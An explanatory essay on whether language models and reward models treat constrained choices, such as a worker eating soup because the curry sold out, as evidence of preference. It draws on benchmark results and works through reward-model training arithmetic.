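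*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* by Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) covers 30 biases in managers' decisions, including the fundamental attribution error. GPT-4o scored 0.18 for this error on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The score measures how much a model's answers differ between two versions of a decision, averaged over many business scenarios. It can't be converted into a discount index because it isn't based on the model's estimates of how likely a preference is before and after a choice.

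In the experiment most easily confused with the Castro essays, GPT-4o wrote essays for or against Vladimir Putin. *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the researchers assigned GPT-4o a side in some conversations. In others, they told it that it could choose, while making clear which kind of essay they needed. GPT-4o's later ratings of Putin as a leader moved towards the side it had argued for, and moved further when it had supposedly been free to choose.

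Jones and Harris asked readers what the writer of an essay really thought. In this study, GPT-4o wrote the essay itself, and the researchers measured how its own stated opinion changed. Its answers depended on whether the prompt described the essay as chosen or assigned. To find out whether GPT-4o discounts assigned essays as evidence of the writer's beliefs, a researcher would have to give it another person's essay, vary only whether that person had a choice, and ask what the writer believes.

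## Recognising a constraint and acting on it

A colleague who knows that the curry had sold out might still order the worker soup the next day because that is what she had. A language model can make the same mistake by correctly answering that she had no choice and then recommending soup anyway. If developers train a reward model on her lunch, its score for soup may rise even though the underlying language model could explain why the lunch is no evidence of her taste.

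### Four measures for one lunch

Finding such a mismatch takes four measurements of the same scene. A researcher can ask whether the worker could have taken curry, how likely she is to prefer soup, and what she will take at her next free lunch, when both dishes are on the counter, she knows which is which and nobody gives her orders. The remaining measure is how much the lunch changes a reward model's scores when it serves as training data. With the usual assumptions, the correct results are:

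| Version | Could she have taken curry? | Probability that she prefers soup | Probability that she takes soup when next free | Effect on soup's score relative to curry's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free and informed | Yes | 0.90 | 0.82 | Rises |
| Told not to take curry | Yes, by disobeying | 0.555 | 0.54 | Rises slightly |
| Curry sold out | No | 0.50 | 0.50 | None |
| Labels swapped | Yes, but she thought she had | 0.10 | 0.18 | Falls |

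If p is the probability that she prefers soup, the probability that she takes it the next time she can choose freely is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). When p is 0.50, this is also 0.50, so a system that gives 0.50 for her preferring soup and 0.82 for her taking it is inconsistent. A researcher can detect this without knowing how many people obey their bosses.

The prediction has to be about a free choice, when both curry and soup are available. If the curry sells out most days, she will probably have soup tomorrow whatever she likes, so a system that predicts soup may be right only because the curry has run out.

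### From knowing to predicting

The best-known evidence on whether models that recognise a constraint also use it to predict behaviour comes from *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which tests ignorance. *SimpleToM* used language models to write 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks an important fact, and three people approved each story. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips in it at the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Models had to say whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, once told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would score 50% on each question.

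| Model | Does she know? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

All five models nearly always recognised that the character didn't know, but most often failed to use this when predicting what she would do. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control because of the snake, without accounting for the fact that the neighbour couldn't see it.

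Reminding a model of its own answer to the first question helped a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on reasonableness. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on reasonableness. Asking the models to think step by step helped much less overall. So the models often had the fact they needed but didn't apply it, although that can't fully explain GPT-4o's errors on reasonableness.

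The lowest scores may exaggerate the problem. The character is unaware in every story, so "no" is always the right answer to the first question and always the wrong answer to the last. A model biased towards "no" would do very well on the first and very badly on the last. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%, so the smaller model's score looks more like bias than understanding. Adding matched stories in which Mary has seen the mould would reveal such a bias. The behaviour question doesn't have this flaw, because its two answers describe actions, and it is also the closest to predicting what the worker will choose for lunch next.

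### Newer models and remembered preferences

Progress up to 2025 was uneven. GPT-5 scored 64.4% on behaviour, the same as Claude 3 Opus, which was released more than a year earlier. Follow-up work from 2026 mostly concerns small or older models. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) tested three models with at most 20 billion parameters on the same stories. Llama 3.1 8B correctly recognised 99.4% of the time what the character knew, but correctly predicted her behaviour 28.9% of the time. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2%. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but lowered the reasonableness score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

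Gu and colleagues had measured 54.6% on reasonableness for the same Llama model, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers pose and score the questions. Saxena and colleagues leave open whether the gap persists in the largest models. These results also can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 behave.

More reasoning does not reliably help. It helped every model with the candy choices that Liu and colleagues used, but *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results on three tests of reasoning about other minds. On the hardest test, where models must work out what one character thinks another thinks, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest effort setting and 0.693 at its highest.

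*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tested whether systems use what they remember about a user when they make recommendations. It gave 16 systems long conversation histories containing 1,000 preferences and constraints, such as a peanut allergy that comes up while the user is getting help with an email. One question asked the system to recall the fact, and a separate request, such as for a Thai dish, tested whether the system used it. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, the best performer, recalled 99.3% of the facts that users had stated outright, but across all the conversations it acted on about two thirds of what it remembered. GPT-4o-mini acted on 16%, or 55% with an added memory system that stores short extracted facts.

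These figures may somewhat understate the models' performance, because a response passed only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's response without any memory. A model that would have suggested a peanut-free dish anyway could therefore fail. The design is a good template for the canteen because it puts both questions about the same fact to the model in separate sessions.

In the sold-out lunch case, the correct action is to leave a record unused, and models have trouble with this too. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether models hold back a stored preference when the context makes it inappropriate. Neither reasoning ability nor instructions to be selective was enough to make them do so reliably. The paper attributes this to training that rewards models for following preferences but rarely shows them when to ignore one.

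### One training step on two lunches

A reward model trained on comparisons can end up with the wrong score even if the language model it is built from understands the scene perfectly. Let r be the score the reward model gives a dish. If the record says "soup over curry", the standard loss, which training tries to reduce, is

$$L = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{soup}} - r_{\text{curry}}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

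Suppose both scores start at 0, so the model gives soup a probability of σ(0) = 0.5. One step of gradient descent raises soup's score by the learning rate times 1 − 0.5, and lowers curry's by the same amount. With a learning rate of 1:

| | Free lunch | Curry sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded label | Soup over curry | Soup over curry |
| Change in soup's score | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Change in curry's score | −0.5 | −0.5 |
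| Probability of soup over curry afterwards | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Change in soup's score with the true choice set | +0.5 | 0 |

The two columns match until the last row because training uses only the label. With the true choice set, soup has probability 1 on the sold-out day, so the loss is 0 and training changes nothing.

More data of the same kind won't help. Suppose the staff are evenly split, and the records cover 100 lunches with a free choice, half of them soup, and 100 where the alternative had sold out, all of them soup. Soup accounts for 150 of the 200 lunches, so the model estimates a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, in soup's favour, when the correct gap is 0.

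The obvious fix is to add a note to the record saying that the curry had sold out. But the model still has to learn what the note means. Suppose each dish's score is now a basic score, a, plus an adjustment, b, that applies only when the note is present (z = 1):

$$r_{\text{dish}} = a_{\text{dish}} + b_{\text{dish}}\,z$$

After one sold-out lunch, soup's basic score and its adjustment each rise by 0.5. The system uses the basic score on days when both dishes are available, and that score has risen exactly as much as it would have without the note. If every record carries the note, the basic score and the adjustment keep rising together, and the system ends up treating half of the gap on sold-out days as taste.

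Lunches where people chose freely between the same dishes correct this. In the example with 200 lunches, the best fit puts the basic gap at 0 and attributes all the extra soup choices to the adjustment. The designers then have to ask for the score on a day when neither dish is sold out, because on a sold-out day the model will give soup a very high score that reflects only what was left in the kitchen.

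Prior knowledge could also correct it. Suppose the reward model starts out giving soup a 99% chance whenever the note says that the curry is gone. The step is then 0.01 instead of 0.5, and the basic gap moves by 0.02 instead of 1. A language model has learned from its training text that people eat what is available. But developers usually turn it into a reward model by adding a new output that produces the score, and this output may not reflect that knowledge at the start.

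There is indirect evidence that such expectations matter. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) trained language models on examples of an unwanted trait, with a prompt that asked for the trait. The models then showed the trait less when the prompt was absent. The paper suggests that the prompt made the examples less surprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change in general. A note that the soup pot was empty might have a similar effect, although those experiments trained models to imitate text and did not involve reward models.

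Reward models don't always make good use of context, either. *RMGAP* (2026) tests them with prompts that each call for a different style of answer, such as a precise legal definition of armed robbery or a casual explanation for teenagers. One recent model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, averaged about 70%. A reward model that sometimes misses an explicit request for a style may well miss a constraint that is only implied, such as an empty pot.

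### An experiment on the learned scores

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of this gap, but it would not be hard to run. A researcher could build a reward model from an open language model. She invents 400 pairs of dishes with unfamiliar names, so that the model's earlier training does not favour either dish, and writes ten lunch records for each pair, with the same dish chosen every time. She randomly assigns 100 pairs to each of four conditions: the diner chose freely, the other dish was sold out, the diner was ordered to take the dish, or the labels were swapped. She then trains one copy of the reward model on records that describe these circumstances and another on the same records with the descriptions removed.

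Both copies then score every dish in a new scene where both dishes in the pair are on the counter. For each condition, the researcher averages how much higher the chosen dish scores than the other, after subtracting any difference from before training. These averages replace the shifts in log odds in the discount index, which should be 1 for sold-out lunches. As a check on the procedure, the index should be about 0 for the copy that never saw the circumstances.

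The original language model answers the other three questions about the same scenes in separate conversations. If its stated probabilities give an index of 0.95 for sold-out lunches and the learned scores give 0.10, the model can recognise the constraint but training has not used that ability. If both indices are low, the model did not understand the scene, and the training method is not the main problem.

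Two additions would help explain a low index. The researcher could check whether the trained model expects people to take the remaining dish when a new, unfamiliar one has sold out. If it does, it has learned what the note means but has also raised the basic score. She could also add free lunches for some of the sold-out pairs. Based on the gradient example, the index for those pairs should rise, and if it doesn't, the model is probably ignoring the note. The control with the empty tripe pot would also help explain a low index.

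### Filtering and annotating the records

If the records include the time the curry ran out, designers can delete every lunch after that time. The system then takes no training step on those lunches, which is correct when an option was unavailable. But it also learns nothing about people who always eat late, and they may have different tastes.

Filtering out constrained choices is riskier when the constraint is pressure. Designers might delete the lunches where someone obeyed the boss, because those show almost nothing about preferences, and keep the ones where someone defied him. Every remaining lunch under the order would then be curry. It is safer to keep all the lunches under an order or delete them all, whatever people chose.

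If designers can estimate the strength of the order, a better way to handle pressure is to add that strength to the gap between the scores before calculating the loss. With the usual strength of 3.6, a lunch where she obeys the order moves the gap by about 0.05 towards soup, and one where she defies it moves the gap by about 1.95 towards curry.

Assistants that remember their users already do some of this filtering and labelling. *MemBubble* (2026) uses a language model to separate stable preferences from one-off requests for help. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) attach to each belief about a user the evidence for it, the situations it applies to and whether it still holds. They point out that a gift for a friend is weak evidence of the buyer's own taste. The evidence entry would be a natural place to record "curry had sold out". HabitusMem did better than other memory systems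 on two tests of personalised assistance, but those tests covered preferences that change, apply only sometimes or are expressed indirectly. They did not measure whether the system would infer less from a choice with no alternative.

Lang and colleagues' correction for raters' beliefs, which deals with ignorance, is the closest to a tested remedy among the methods already described. Tests of the approaches below used free choices or entirely different tasks.

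### Putting the explanation into words

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) starts from a mismatch between how language models explain choices and how they are trained on them. Asked why a student chose Brown University over Penn State, people would mention small classes, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet. Language models also give reasonable explanations in words, but standard training on the same choice treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. If a model can explain a choice sensibly in text, developers could try to feed that explanation into training.

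The method prompts a language model for reasons to pick each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. It finds the direction in the preference model's numerical representation that corresponds to each dimension, and restricts the model to learning preferences along those directions. People can also see what the model has inferred from a choice, phrased as a statement about their tastes, and correct it.

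In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, the named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of random directions, by 8.1 and 6.8 percentage points respectively. Letting people confirm or remove inferences added 4.5 points for the dilemmas but made no reliable difference for films. Letting them adjust the strength of each inference added 2.3 and 2.6 points. People preferred the summaries based on their feedback in every case, including the one where predictions hadn't reliably improved, so approval is a poor guide to whether a correction worked.

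All these choices were made freely between two visible options. The method would need changes for the canteen, because its dimensions describe the options themselves and not whether anything else was available. The worker could remove the inference that she likes soup, but this would only weaken it, because the formula that Wojtowicz and colleagues use treats her feedback as a starting estimate and still counts the record of soup over curry in full. A version for constrained choices would have to let her correction delete that record or change its choice set.

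A simpler option is to give the reward model a written explanation along with the case. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) did something like this for judging whether an AI agent's response leaks private information. Untrained models were close to chance at predicting which response people preferred, and training an agent on their judgments made the agent worse. When the same kind of model was given human annotations for each prompt, it became the best source of reward in the study. Someone would still have to write an explanation for each lunch, such as "the curry had gone", or trust a language model to write it.

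### Teaching with a Bayesian assistant

Another approach is to train the language model to update its beliefs correctly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had models recommend one of three flights to a simulated user over five rounds. After each round, the model was told which flight the user wanted, but not the user's preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time. After five rounds, an ideal Bayesian assistant recommended the right flight 81% of the time. Gemma 2 9B did so 37% of the time, which was barely above guessing and no better than after one round.

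The researchers then trained copies of Gemma on example conversations. Accuracy rose to 61% when the assistant in the examples always knew the right flight, and to 76% when the examples came from the Bayesian assistant, including its wrong guesses. Early in a conversation, the right answer depends on tastes the user hasn't yet revealed, so a model can't learn from that answer how to reason from the evidence. The Bayesian assistant's guesses depend only on evidence the model has also seen. The training carried over to hotels, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66%, and to online shopping.

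These experiments also show a gap between knowing and acting. Qiu and colleagues asked the models to rate the user's preferences, for example for price, on a scale of 1 to 5. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than the ones the models made themselves. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* looked for the cause by decoding the trained Gemma models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity. The copy trained on right answers held more information about the user than its recommendations used, while the copy trained on Bayesian guesses recommended about as well as its beliefs allowed. This suggests that the kind of training affects whether a model acts on what it has inferred, as well as what it infers.

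The simulated users always picked their favourite of three flights, none of which was sold out, hidden or forbidden. The study's closest test of discounting uninformative choices was whether models learned more from informative ones, such as a choice between flights that differ only in price. The original Gemma did not, and the copy trained on Bayesian guesses did so the most. That is encouraging, but a model trained only on free choices could also learn that every choice reflects a preference.

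To teach discounting of choices that are weak evidence of preference, the example conversations would have to include sold-out flights, mistaken prices and employers who insist on the cheapest fare, and the Bayesian assistant would have to take these into account. The assistant would also have to state probabilities, not only its best guess, because that guess is soup whether the worker chose freely or obeyed an order.
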